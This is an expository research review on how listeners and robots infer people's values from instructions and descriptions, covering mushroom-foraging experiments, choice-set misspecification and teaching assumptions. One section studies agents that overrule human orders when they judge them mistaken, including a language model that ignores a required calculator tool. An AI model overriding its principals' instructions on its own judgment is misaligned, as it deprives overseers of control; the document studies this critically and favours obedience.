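Jeon and colleagues show that treating a command as the speaker's choice among possible commands gives the Rational Speech Acts model. Their example is "Do not go into the water", which a robot could obey by never moving. Someone who wanted the robot to stand still would have told it to, so a robot that considers the other possible commands can rule that reading out.

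A shared framework lets the robot combine different kinds of evidence by multiplying their probabilities, provided the pieces are independent given the reward function. The robot can also work out which kind of evidence to ask for next. In simulations, demonstrations were the most useful early on, when the robot knew little, and comparisons between two paths were better later for fine-tuning. But the framework scores a command by the behaviour it would produce in the present task. Sumers and colleagues model a speaker who also averages over situations they can't see, which is why the same words can support broader conclusions when the horizon is long.

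Jeon and colleagues also point out that when several kinds of feedback are available, the person's decision to use one of them is a choice too, which they call a meta-choice. In one of their simulations, a person could either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off, and every available correction led through lava. The robot became more confident that lava was bad when it took into account that the person had chosen the off switch over a correction. The same reasoning applies to a guide who gives an instruction when a description was available. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, a robot that treated the choice as evidence drew badly wrong conclusions, and Jeon and colleagues recommend dropping that assumption for people who seem to choose this way.

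More recent systems apply this reasoning to ordinary sentences. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) describes an assistant that observes a person's actions and words, and uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with each possible goal would be to say those words. It identified the person's goal much more accurately than either a language model that followed instructions literally or a system that only observed actions. It infers only the person's current goal, not the weights that would explain their goals in general.

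### Getting the alternatives wrong

All of these inferences depend on what other options the speaker had, and the listener usually has to guess what those options were. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper, larger one next to it. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

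A robot can be wrong about which set of options a person chose from. Freedman and colleagues sorted such errors into five classes and simulated each in grid worlds with lava. In every class the median loss was zero, because the robot's beliefs usually didn't shift enough to change what it did. They also proved that if the person would have made the same choice from either of two sets, mistaking the first set for the second does as much harm, on average, as the reverse mistake does good.

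One class was far worse than the others in the comparison. Its loss averaged 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, while the next worst class averaged 0.23. In this class, the robot imagines better options that the person didn't have and overlooks some of the bad options they did have. The person's choice can then look like the worst available, so the robot infers the opposite of the truth.

The same thing can happen with mushrooms. Suppose the guide sees only a solid blue mushroom and a striped blue one, and sensibly says "take the solid blue one", but the tourist thinks the guide was choosing among a solid blue, a solid red and a solid green. With β = 3, the tourist will favour weights with green and blue swapped over the true weights by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000. If the tourist had included the striped blue mushroom as a fourth option, the solid blue one would not have looked like the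 guide's worst option, but the tourist would still have been badly misled about colour. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, on the grounds that it makes the worst kind of error less likely.

### When should an agent overrule an order?

If the tourist can infer the guide's values, it can also notice when an instruction conflicts with them. For example, a tired guide might say "take the striped red one" after preferring spots all morning. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask in *Should Robots be Obedient?* whether an agent in that position should follow the instruction.

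In their model, a person who knows the reward function gives the agent an order at each step. The agent doesn't know the reward function, but it wants the same outcome as the person and can choose whether to obey. The person usually gives the best order but sometimes makes mistakes, and worse mistakes are rarer. As in the mushroom world, rewards are weighted sums of features and each step is separate from the next. Milli and colleagues compare an agent that always obeys with one that estimates the weights from all the orders so far and then does whatever is best according to its estimate. They measure two things:

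- Obedience is the probability that the agent does what the person ordered.
- The autonomy advantage is the expected reward from the agent's own choice minus the expected reward from following the order.

An agent that always obeys has an autonomy advantage of zero by definition, so any gain has to come from sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model of the person does at least as well on average by acting on its estimate as by obeying. Because rewards are weighted sums, the expected reward of an action is its reward under the average of the weights the agent still considers possible. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, and the ordered action is one of its options, so its pick can't have a lower expected reward than the ordered action. If the person never makes mistakes, the ordered action is best under every set of weights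 that fits the orders so far, so the best agent obeys.

An agent can gain more by overruling instructions when the person giving them is more careless. At the patch in our example, a guide with β = 3 gives instructions worth 0.995 on average, so even an agent that knew the weights perfectly would gain only 0.005 by overruling them. A guide with β = 1 names the wrong mushroom about 16 percent of the time, and the possible gain rises to 0.35. But careless instructions are also worse evidence of what the person values. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that agents serving more error-prone people eventually gained more but took longer to do so.

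As the agent learned, it obeyed less often, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. One might want it to defer more at the start, which depends partly on how it estimates the weights. An agent that uses the weights that make the orders so far most likely (the maximum likelihood estimate) will follow the first order it receives if any agent of this type would. Its behavior also stays the same if it is wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. The theoretically optimal agent, which averages over all possible weights, has neither property.

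### Missing features

The guarantee holds only if the agent's model is right, and Milli and colleagues tested what happens when the agent has the wrong list of features. In their simulations, each step offered ten actions, and the person cared about ten features. Giving the agent extra, irrelevant features did little harm. It was more obedient than it should have been, but it still did better than an agent that always obeyed, and it eventually learned to ignore the extra features. An agent with too few features was less obedient than it should have been, and its autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the person would have been better off with an agent that always obeyed.

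This is because an agent of this type never carries out an order that no set of weights could justify. If it knows about only one feature, the best action is always the one with the most or the least of that feature, so the agent will refuse an order to take any of the other eight actions, however often the order is repeated. With more features, more of the ten actions are best under some set of weights, so the agent can explain more of the orders it hears.

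Missing features also lead the agent to misjudge which features matter. Imagine that the guide can tell when a mushroom is rotten and the tourist can't. The guide keeps passing over rotten green mushrooms for fresh red ones, and the tourist concludes that green is bad. When the guide finally points to a fresh green mushroom, the tourist takes this for a mistake and picks a red one. More orders to pick fresh red mushrooms over rotten green ones would only make the tourist more confident that green is bad.

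Milli and colleagues' remedy is a trial period in which the agent obeys every order for a fixed number of steps, ten in their experiment. For each of those orders, the agent checks whether it would have obeyed if that had been the first order it ever received. An agent with the right features should nearly always pass this check. If it fails too often, it probably has the wrong features, so it keeps obeying indefinitely. In the simulations, agents that did this earned more than unmodified ones when features were missing and did as well when none were.

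The check detects orders that the agent can't explain, so it is useless in a world where the agent can explain any order. This is true of the mushroom world, where each of the nine mushrooms is the best one under some set of weights. A tourist who knows nothing about rot would pass the check every time and then start overruling the guide. An agent in such a world would have to look for orders that contradict each other instead.

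Milli and colleagues conclude that agents should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. The same difficulty comes up with language-model agents. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) discusses a model that does simple arithmetic itself when its instructions require it to use a calculator tool. Even if the answer is right, this may be a mistake, because the developer may have wanted the tool for a reason the model doesn't know about, such as keeping a record of each calculation. The paper recommends that developers say explicitly which instructions are binding and which are advice. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) think that a machine that always does what it is asked would be less useful and possibly unsafe, but that operators should refuse to accept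 non-compliance when the machine is wrong.

An agent that doubts an order can also ask about it. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had a robot arm work out which features its teacher had neglected. Someone showing the robot how to carry coffee might steer carefully around a laptop but pay little attention to how close the cup gets to a person. The robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it seemed to learn about the person. It then asks the teacher to choose between two paths that differ in their distance from the person, and to focus on that distance. In simulations with few questions, discarding the unreliable beliefs improved on a standard method by up to 30.8 percent. However, the robot can only ask about features on the list it starts with.

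## How can a listener tell a one-off instruction from a lasting preference?

A guide who says "take the spotted red one" may be thinking only of this patch, or may want the tourist to remember the advice all week. To infer the guide's values, a pragmatic listener needs to know how far ahead the guide is thinking (the horizon H), which people seldom say. An assistant with a memory has the same problem whenever a user makes a request that it could store as a preference.

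### Two ways to get the horizon wrong

Return to the patch with a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one. Suppose the guide can say only "take the spotted red one" or "green is worth +2", and chooses between them with β = 3. The tourist knows every feature weight except green, which they think is equally likely to be +2 or −2. The guide gives the instruction with these probabilities:

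| | H = 1 | H = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Green is worth +2 | 0.993 | 0.257 |
| Green is worth −2 | 0.993 | 0.971 |

As before, the value of green makes no difference at H = 1. At H = 4, a guide who likes green will usually mention it, and a guide who dislikes green has good reason not to praise it.

Now suppose the guide has H = 1 and gives the instruction about one patch, but the tourist assumes H = 4 and treats it as a general rule. The tourist takes the guide's silence about green as a bad sign and lowers their estimate of the chance that green is good from 50 percent to 0.257 / (0.257 + 0.971), or 21 percent. The tourist will then avoid green mushrooms, which are the best ones.

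The opposite mistake wastes information. If the guide has H = 4 and says "green is worth +2" but the tourist assumes H = 1, the tourist still puts the chance that green is good at 50 percent, because a guide who cared only about this patch would be equally unlikely to say this whether green was good or not. The mistake can also mislead the tourist about other features. A guide with H = 1 would have pointed out the spotted red mushroom if it were any good, so a tourist who is unsure about textures will take the remark as evidence against spots and favour weights with spotted and striped swapped over the true weights by 109 to 1. This tourist treats the remark only as a choice between two options and ignores its fixed meaning, whereas a literal listener would have learned that green is good.

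In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, mistaking a one-off instruction for a lasting preference left a pragmatic listener worse off than a literal one. The speaker considered only the present patch (H = 1) and could choose from all 39 utterances, while the listener assumed horizons from 1 to 10. The losses came when the listener assumed too long a horizon. When it assumed the right one, inference helped a great deal at later patches, because what a speaker says with only the present in mind carries over badly if taken at face value.

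### Is it safer to assume that nobody is teaching?

A listener who must guess might prefer the guess that does less harm if wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, study this choice for robots that learn from demonstrations. A person showing a robot a path may just be taking a good one, or may be choosing one that teaches the robot what matters.

In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on pavement but doesn't know whether they may walk on grass. If grass is allowed, someone who isn't teaching is equally likely to take either route, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot sees a person take the pavement. If it assumes the person is teaching, it concludes that grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person isn't teaching, and it began with even odds, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that grass is forbidden. A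 robot that assumes teaching makes the same kind of inference as the tourist who took the guide's silence about green as evidence against it.

Milli and Dragan call the robot that doesn't expect teaching "literal", but it is not a literal listener in the sense used for the tourist, since it still infers the person's values from what they do. They prove that the four pairings of person and robot always rank in this order, from best to worst:

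1. A teacher with a robot that expects teaching
2. A teacher with a robot that doesn't
3. A non-teacher with a robot that doesn't expect teaching
4. A non-teacher with a robot that does

The first pairing, a teacher with a robot that expects teaching, is at least as good as the second, a teacher with a robot that doesn't, because the robot that expects teaching is by definition the best possible partner for a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third, a non-teacher with a robot that doesn't expect teaching, because a teacher has adjusted their behaviour to help that robot, and the proof assumes only that this adjustment does no harm. The third is at least as good as the fourth, a non-teacher with a robot that expects teaching, because the robot that doesn't expect teaching is the best partner for a non-teacher. The second and fourth pairings are the mismatched ones, so wrongly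 expecting a teacher is never better than wrongly expecting a non-teacher.

To test this on people, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment with sixty participants. Each participant moved through a grid to a goal worth 10 points, crossing tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile, so there were eight possible reward functions. In one condition, participants simply played for points. In the other, they learned that another person would watch their path and then play on a different grid, and that they would earn that person's points as a bonus. These participants often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles. The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was correct.

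As the theory predicts, a robot did significantly worse when it expected teaching from people who were not teaching than when it made the reverse mistake. Even with people who were trying to teach, the robot that expected teaching did slightly worse than the one that didn't, though that difference was not significant. It had done better with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly.

One reason is that people differ. In the ordinary condition, the non-teaching model was the better fit for 89.7 percent of people, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70 percent of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which only 70 percent taught, the robot that expected teaching lost about ten points of accuracy, falling to 90 percent, while the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. They also simulated people who mixed the two styles from step to step.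 The robot that expected teaching was right 97 percent of the time when everyone had an even mix, but only 90 percent when the mix was fitted to each person separately. A loss of ten points is still too small to explain the result with real people, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

The mixed model predicted the teachers' paths much better than either pure model, but a robot using it was no better at guessing the reward function. Milli and Dragan show how this can happen with an example of nine observations. One model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as a second model does, but a robot using the first gives the true goals a joint probability of 0.125, compared with 0.148 for a robot using the second. Much of the first model's advantage comes from predicting an action that only one goal could have produced, which a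 robot can interpret correctly with either model.

The second step of the proof can fail for horizons, so the proof doesn't establish that the tourist should assume H = 1. That step requires a guide who plans ahead to be at least as helpful to a tourist who assumes H = 1 as a guide who doesn't plan ahead. But the guide in Sumers and colleagues' model plans for a literal listener, and as the example above shows, a tourist who assumes H = 1 can badly misread a remark meant for later patches. When Sumers and colleagues tested these listeners on human speakers with horizons of 1, 2 and 4, assuming H = 4 worked better than assuming H = 1.

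### Inferring the horizon and the weights together

The tourist doesn't have to settle on one horizon. Sumers and colleagues propose a listener that considers several and adds up the results:

P(w | u, s) ∝ P(w) · Σ P(u | w, s, H) · P(H)

The sum runs over the possible horizons, and P(H) is the probability the tourist gave each one before the guide spoke. If the guide would rarely have said u at a given horizon, that horizon contributes little to the sum. Lin and colleagues' flight-booking model has a related setting, "nearsightedness", for how much speakers focus on the choice at hand.

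Suppose the tourist thinks H = 1 and H = 4 are equally likely, and for the moment hold the weights at their true values. The earlier scores for the two utterances give these steps:

- At H = 1 the instruction scores 1 and the description −0.67. The guide gives the instruction with probability e³ / (e³ + e⁻²) = 0.993.
- At H = 4 the instruction scores 0.44 and the description 0.79. The guide gives the instruction with probability 0.257 and the description with probability 0.743.
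- After hearing the instruction, the tourist believes H = 1 with probability 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.257), or 79 percent.
- After hearing the description, the tourist believes H = 1 with probability 0.007 / (0.007 + 0.743), or 1 percent.

The description is much stronger evidence about the horizon than the instruction is. A guide with H = 1 has almost no reason to mention green at a patch without any, but a guide with H = 4 still gives the instruction about a quarter of the time.

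When the tourist doesn't know the value of green, they must consider all four cells of the table together. Hearing the instruction raises the chance of H = 1 only to 62 percent, because a guide with H = 4 who dislikes green would have given the same instruction. The chance that green is good falls to 39 percent, compared with 21 percent for a tourist who was sure of H = 4. Hearing the description raises the chance that green is good to 95 percent, almost as high as the 96 percent for a tourist who knew that H was 4. The mistake about textures also shrinks, with the odds in favour of the swapped weights falling from 109 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

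In simulations by Sumers and colleagues, a listener that inferred the horizon was more cautious about the speaker's values but avoided the losses from assuming the wrong horizon. It reliably did better than a literal listener, which a listener with a fixed and mistaken horizon did not.

### How far to trust the estimate

The 79 percent and 1 percent figures come from a very small example and change with its assumptions. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the weights at their true values.

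| Assumption | Chance of H = 1 after the instruction | Chance of H = 1 after the description |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 79% | 1% |
| The longer horizon is 2, not 4 | 58% | 2% |
| H is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 | 37% | 0.2% |
| The guide is less reliable (β = 1) | 67% | 21% |
| The guide can also say "spotted is worth +2" | 76% | 1% |
| The guide can only name the three mushrooms in view | 52% | – |
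| Half of all guides always give instructions | 61% | 1% |
| One guide in ten always gives descriptions | 79% | 12% |

The prior matters most for instructions. The third row uses the six horizons that Sumers and colleagues gave their simulated listener, which therefore initially assigns H = 1 a probability of only one in six. An instruction roughly doubles that probability, but a longer horizon is still more likely. A tourist who begins 90 percent sure that H = 4 will still think it more likely than not after one instruction, but a tourist who begins 90 percent sure that H = 1 will abandon that belief after one remark about green. So the tourist would do well to use whatever else they know when interpreting an instruction. For example, a guide who is about to catch a bus is probably thinking about later patches, while a guide with the whole day free may only be thinking about this one.

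The tourist also needs to know what else the guide could have said. If the guide could only name the mushrooms in view, both kinds of guide would usually name the best one, and an instruction would tell the tourist almost nothing about the horizon. An instruction is informative when the guide passed up a remark that would have been useful later. Not every description points to a long horizon, either. If the guide can also say "spotted is worth +2", that remark leaves the chance of H = 1 at 56 percent, because it is nearly as useful as an instruction at this patch.

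The tourist's list of possible utterances may be too short or too long. In simulations by Freedman and colleagues, a list that was too short tended to make a robot overconfident, while one that was too long tended to make it underconfident. Someone deciding whether to turn a single request into a standing rule would probably rather be underconfident.

Habit is harder to deal with, because some people give instructions however far ahead they are thinking. Of the 99 people whose utterances Sumers and colleagues analysed, three gave only instructions and three gave only descriptions. The other 93 mixed the two in widely varying proportions, although nearly everyone used more descriptions as the horizon grew. A tourist who infers a speaker's horizon from a habit makes the same mistake as the robot of Jeon and colleagues that treated a random choice of feedback as meaningful.

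Hearing more instructions from the same guide doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the tourist hears the guide advise one visitor after another at patches like this one, all with the same horizon. If every guide followed the model, a second instruction would raise the chance of H = 1 from 79 to 94 percent. If half of all guides always give instructions, a second one would raise it only from 61 to 65 percent, and further instructions could never raise it above two thirds. A single description would show that this guide doesn't always give instructions.

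A listener who deals with the same person repeatedly can try to learn that person's habits. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer How End-Users Teach and Learn Through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulate a robot that sorts screws into short and long after a person points to one short screw. The person may have chosen any short screw at random, or may have deliberately picked the longest short screw to show where the boundary lies. A robot that wrongly assumes the choice was deliberate will put the boundary too low. In one test, 90 percent of the simulated people chose deliberately, but the robot initially assigned equal probability to both strategies. If it never updated those probabilities, it did worse than a robot that assumed everyone was deliberate. If it updated its estimates of both the person's strategy and the boundary, it eventually did as well as a robot that was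 given each person's strategy from the start.

The update gave no advantage on the first interaction, when the robot had no evidence yet of the person's habits. Losey and O'Malley's study also used simulated people, who mostly followed strategies on the robot's list, whereas Milli and Dragan's robots gained nothing from a more flexible model of real people. Losey and O'Malley assume that each person's strategy stays the same, though they suggest that a robot could gradually forget old evidence if the strategy changes. A guide's tendency to give orders may well be stable, but the horizon can change with every tourist. The listener can carry over what it has learned about how this guide usually talks at each horizon, but it has to infer the horizon again in each conversation.

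## Which do people choose, and can their values be recovered?

A listener who reasons about why the guide said one thing and not another has to be right about how guides choose their words. Sumers and colleagues tested their account by having people act as the guide. They recorded what each person told a series of tourists, then gave the same words to the model listeners and measured how well each listener chose at other patches.

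### How the experiment worked

The researchers recruited 119 people on Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person learned what the six mushroom features were worth and took a quiz on them. Anyone who failed left with $2, and everyone else continued for $4. After the quiz, participants could open a pop-up that listed the value of every feature and every mushroom, so they didn't have to rely on memory.

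Each participant then advised 28 tourists. The screen showed the mushrooms at the tourist's first patch and whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more patches (H = 1, 2 or 4). Participants knew they would accompany the tourist only to the first patch, and their task was to choose "the most helpful utterance".

Participants chose an utterance by clicking "Instruct Them" or "Teach Them" and filling in drop-down menus. The instruction menus covered all nine mushrooms. The description menus allowed only 16 of the 30 descriptions in the simulations, because Sumers and colleagues wanted both kinds of utterance to take about the same effort. They removed red, solid and the value 0, which left green, blue, spotted and striped, each with a value of −2, −1, +1 or +2. Colours may also be more noticeable than textures, so the researchers shuffled the values between features for each participant,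 then translated the answers back to the usual scheme.

Participants never found out which mushrooms the tourists picked, so they couldn't learn by trial and error which kind of advice worked better. Their choices therefore show what they thought would help.

Eight extra tourists served as attention checks. For these, the participant had to describe a given texture and could choose only between +1 and −1. The researchers excluded anyone who chose the true value fewer than seven times. After the quiz and these checks, 99 participants remained, with 2,772 utterances in total.

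### What people chose

Participants gave 1,203 instructions and 1,569 descriptions. They favoured instructions for tourists with one pick and descriptions for tourists with two or four. The sample sizes in the paper's statistical tests imply that 939 of the utterances were for tourists with one pick. If more than half of those were instructions, then between 14 and 40 percent of the utterances for the other tourists were instructions.

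Sumers and colleagues used chi-squared tests to compare the distributions of utterances at each horizon. The change from H = 1 to H = 2 was large (χ² = 336.1, p < 0.001), and the change from H = 2 to H = 4 was small (χ² = 40.3, p = 0.04). Cramér's V, a standard measure of effect size from 0 to 1, was 0.43 for the first change and 0.15 for the second. The tests treat a participant's 28 choices as independent, which they probably weren't, so the evidence for a change between H = 2 and H = 4 is weak.

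The model also predicts that most of the change comes with the second patch. People switched less completely than the simulated guide did, but one wouldn't expect a clean switch from a guide who makes mistakes. In the patch with a spotted red mushroom, a striped red one and a solid blue one, for example, a model guide with H = 1, β = 3 and the participants' menus gives an instruction only 39 percent of the time, because "spotted is worth +2" and "spotted is worth +1" work nearly as well as naming the spotted red mushroom. So a participant who described a feature to a tourist with one pick had not necessarily misunderstood the task.

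Nearly everyone used both instructions and descriptions, but the count is 96 of 99 people in the paper's main text and 93 in an appendix caption. The caption's count excludes the three people who gave only instructions and the three who gave only descriptions. Subtracting just one of those groups from 99 would give 96, so 93 is probably right.

The instructions almost always named a mushroom with a positive value, and 43 percent named the spotted green one, the best of the nine. A guide who always named the best mushroom in view would name the spotted green one at only a third of patches. Participants must therefore have given instructions more often at patches where it grew, or sometimes named it when it wasn't there.

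### How much the listeners recovered

For each utterance, Sumers and colleagues calculated the future reward of the literal listener and of four pragmatic listeners that differed only in how they treated the horizon. Random picking earns 0 on this measure and perfect knowledge earns 1.75.

| Listener | Future reward | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 | 45% |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 47% |
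| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 52% |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 53% |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 54% |

After a single remark, the best listener scores a little over halfway between guessing and perfect choices. The measure counts mistakes about values only when they change which mushroom the listener picks, so a listener could score well with some of the weights wrong.

All four pragmatic listeners did significantly better than the literal one, and the gains were largest when the speaker had a short horizon. The listener that always assumed H = 1 gained least. Participants made many of their remarks with later patches in mind, and this listener failed to use much of the information in those remarks.

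Surprisingly, inferring the horizon worked slightly better than knowing it, by 0.011 (95 percent confidence interval 0.006 to 0.017). If a listener has a correct model of the speaker, an extra true fact shouldn't hurt on average. Sumers and colleagues conclude that the model wasn't quite correct, because people didn't follow the theory perfectly even when the experiment controlled the horizon.

This could happen when a participant knows that the tourist will visit four patches but thinks mainly about the one on the screen, and says "take the spotted red one". A listener told the true horizon, H = 4, wrongly assumes that the participant weighed up all four patches and had some reason not to praise green. A listener unsure of the horizon is less suspicious of green, because the instruction itself suggests that the participant was thinking about one patch.

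The effect of β fits this explanation. A higher β means that the listener trusts the speaker more to choose words as the model predicts. At β = 1, the listener that knew the horizon did better than the one that inferred it, by 0.87 to 0.85. The two were level at 0.93 at β = 2, and the listener that inferred the horizon did better from β = 3 upward, so knowing the horizon was a disadvantage only for listeners that trusted the model heavily. Since the gap is about 0.01 out of 1.75, a listener in this setting loses almost nothing by not being told the horizon.

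### Inference helped with instructions and slightly hurt with descriptions

The averages in the table hide a split between the two kinds of utterance. Compared with taking the words literally, inferring both the horizon and the weights changed future reward as follows:

| | Number of utterances | Average change in future reward |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 1,203 | +0.42 |
| Descriptions | 1,569 | −0.07 |

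Inference helped with instructions because it turned each one into estimates of the feature weights, which are useful even where the named mushroom doesn't grow.

The loss on descriptions occurs because the pragmatic listener assumes the model guide, who exaggerates whenever doing so leads the tourist to better mushrooms. When this listener hears "spotted is worth +1", it still treats +2 as quite possible. But the participants nearly always gave the true value, so a literal listener was right to believe them.

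The pragmatic listener also assumes that a guide will mention what matters most, so it concludes from a description that the other features' values are probably closer to zero, whether positive or negative. This is sensible after "green is worth +2", since the textures do matter less, but wrong after a remark about spots, because green and blue matter twice as much as spots do.

A listener that made inferences from instructions but simply believed descriptions would have averaged about 0.98 on the same utterances, better than any of the five listeners Sumers and colleagues tested.

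The split also changes the comparison between the two kinds of utterance. An instruction to take a mushroom worth v has a literal future reward of v/4. If 43 percent of the instructions named the mushroom worth 3 and nearly all the rest named one worth 1 or 2, the instructions averaged somewhere between 0.47 and 0.61 when taken literally. For all utterances together to average 0.79, the descriptions must have averaged between 0.93 and 1.04. Adding the changes in the table gives these rough ranges:

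| | Taken literally | With inference |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 0.47 to 0.61 | 0.89 to 1.03 |
| Descriptions | 0.93 to 1.04 | 0.86 to 0.97 |

So the descriptions carried over much better than the instructions for a listener that took them literally, but for one that asked why the speaker had chosen those words, the two were about equally useful. A large part of the case against instructions is really a case against literal listeners. (Participants chose which kind to give, and chose instructions mostly for tourists with one pick, so these figures don't show what would happen if someone forced them to use one kind throughout.)

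### Combining advice with experience

A real tourist would also learn from the mushrooms it picked. Sumers and colleagues simulated this with Thompson sampling, a standard method for balancing the need to try unfamiliar options against the wish to choose good ones. The agent starts with vague beliefs about the feature weights and repeats three steps at each patch:

1. It draws one set of weights at random from its current beliefs.
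2. It takes the mushroom that would be best if those weights were true.
3. It sees how good the mushroom was, with some random noise, and updates its beliefs.

While the beliefs are vague, the draws differ widely, so the agent tries many kinds of mushroom. As evidence builds up, the draws become more alike and the agent settles on the good kinds.

To include what the guide said, the researchers changed the first step. The agent now draws at least 100 sets of weights and chooses one at random, favouring sets that are likely under the pragmatic listener model, given the utterance. The literal agent treats descriptions similarly, almost never choosing a set that contradicts the description. It can't rule such sets out completely because a few participants said false things. If the utterance was an instruction, the literal agent takes the named mushroom wherever it grows and uses ordinary Thompson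 sampling everywhere else.

Each agent went through 25 patches five times for each of the 2,772 utterances. The researchers measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best option.

| Agent | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|
| No advice | 12.14 |
| Literal | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 9.55 |
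| Pragmatic, knows H | 9.42 |

A single remark reduced regret by about a fifth when the listener drew inferences from it. The reduction was 2.6, roughly what a perfect chooser earns in one and a half picks. It wasn't larger because the agent could learn well from experience in this simulation. Without advice, the agent earned about 1.26 per pick over the 25 patches, more than the 0.94 that the best listener could expect from an utterance without any experience. Sumers and colleagues made the task easy on purpose, to show that advice helps even someone who could manage alone, and they note that advice would be more valuable if rewards were noisier. It would presumably also be more valuable if a bad pick could be fatal, since advice helps most before the agent has tried anything.

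Knowing the horizon now worked slightly better than inferring it (a difference of 0.12, p = 0.03). Sumers and colleagues suggest this is because the listener that infers the horizon is less certain about the weights. Future reward depends on the average of the listener's beliefs, but Thompson sampling acts on a single draw from them, so a listener with more widely spread beliefs more often acts on a bad guess.

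### Why strict obedience stalls

The literal agent did better at first than the agent with no advice, because the named mushroom was usually decent and the agent learned from eating it. Later its progress stalled. The 57 percent of instructions that named something other than the spotted green mushroom were often sensible at the patch where the participant gave them. But the agent kept obeying them wherever the named mushroom grew, even when it had good reason to think a better one grew beside it.

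How much reward an agent loses by obeying depends on the instruction. An agent told to take the solid green mushroom makes a mistake only where a spotted green one grows beside it, which happens at one patch in twelve. Each mistake loses 1, so the agent loses about 2 on average over 25 patches. An agent told to take the spotted red mushroom also has to pass up solid green ones, and loses about 6 over 25 patches. That loss is half the total regret of an agent with no advice, and it keeps growing at the same rate however much the agent learns. An agent can obey forever without losing reward only if the instruction is "take the spotted green one".

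Sumers and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an agent could follow instructions early on and gradually shift to acting on its own beliefs. This shift would work best for an agent whose beliefs about the relevant features are sound, a condition that also limited the case for overruling orders.

### Limits of the experiment

The participants were assigned values, which they read as whole numbers from a table and could check at any time. Someone telling an assistant how to plan a holiday has to work out what they want before they can say it, and may change their mind while doing so. Sumers and colleagues note that their approach assumes a fixed reward function.

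All the participants also had the same values, except that the shuffling changed which features were good. Everyone worked with three features worth +2, 0 and −2 and three worth +1, 0 and −1. The experiment therefore shows that the listeners could recover one reward function from many people's words, but not that they could tell apart two people who wanted different things. A listener whose errors happened to suit this pattern of values would also have seemed more accurate than it was.

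The menus helped the listeners too. The pragmatic listeners had the exact list of 25 things each participant could have said, whereas a listener in ordinary conversation has to guess the alternatives. Every word also had a fixed meaning that speaker and listener shared.

The training may also have encouraged the pattern of choices the theory predicts. A page headed "Instruct or Teach?" explained that instructions are for a specific mushroom and that teaching gives general information. Nobody told participants to instruct some tourists and teach others, but the results only show that people can use the distinction after it is explained, which is weaker than showing that they would draw it unprompted.

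A smaller worry is that Sumers and colleagues chose β = 3 after trying every whole number from 1 to 10 on the participants' own utterances. They had no separate data to check the choice. This can't explain why the listeners that inferred or knew the horizon did better than the literal listener. Even at the worst setting, the listener that inferred the horizon earned 0.85 and the one that knew it earned 0.87, while the literal listener earned 0.79. The finding that inferring the horizon beats knowing it is less secure, because it disappears at low values of β.

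Each tourist heard one remark and couldn't reply. A tourist who could ask "Is it the spots or the colour?" might have to infer much less.

### Later experiments

No direct replication seems to have appeared by late 2026, but some later studies relax these limits.

*Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) used free text instead of menus, and ten simple video games instead of single picks. Players had to discover the rules of each game. The study had 120 participants in three groups of 40. One group learned only by playing, another also read advice from an earlier human player, and the third read advice from a computer model that had played the game. After each game, participants wrote advice for people who had never played it.

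The computer model learned from advice and play together:

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

Here T is a possible set of rules for the game, E is what the player has experienced and L is the advice. As with the mushroom tourist, the learner favours possibilities that would have led the speaker to say what they said, but in this case nobody listed the possible utterances. Colas and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely a person who believed the rules T would be to write the exact message L. For example, the message "avoid yellow at all cost!" raised the probability of rules under which yellow objects kill the player.

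Advice helped both people and the model avoid dangerous objects and make key discoveries sooner, whether it came from a person or a model. This is good evidence that inference from a choice of words can work when speakers aren't choosing from a menu. It is weaker evidence that values can be recovered, because the players were passing on what they had learned about a game, including how to win it, not what they personally liked.

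Researchers can also ask people for the reasons behind their choices. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, had people compare two examples and also say which features of an example they preferred. Like an instruction, a comparison alone shows which option the person favours but not why, while the answer about features works more like a description. Asking for both produced accurate reward functions with fewer comparisons than asking for comparisons alone, and the researchers tested the method on people with a mushroom-foraging task. Because participants were asked for both kinds of information, the study doesn't show which kind they would have volunteered.

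*How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024) describes experiments in which language models played the guide and chose what to tell a tourist when some true remarks were useless and some false ones were helpful. Training on human feedback made the models both more honest and more helpful. Getting smaller models to reason step by step made them more helpful but often less honest.

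The participants' preference for true descriptions was the clearest mismatch between the 2022 model and what people did. Sumers, Ho and colleagues responded in *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* with a model of a speaker who cares about both what the listener will believe and what they will do.

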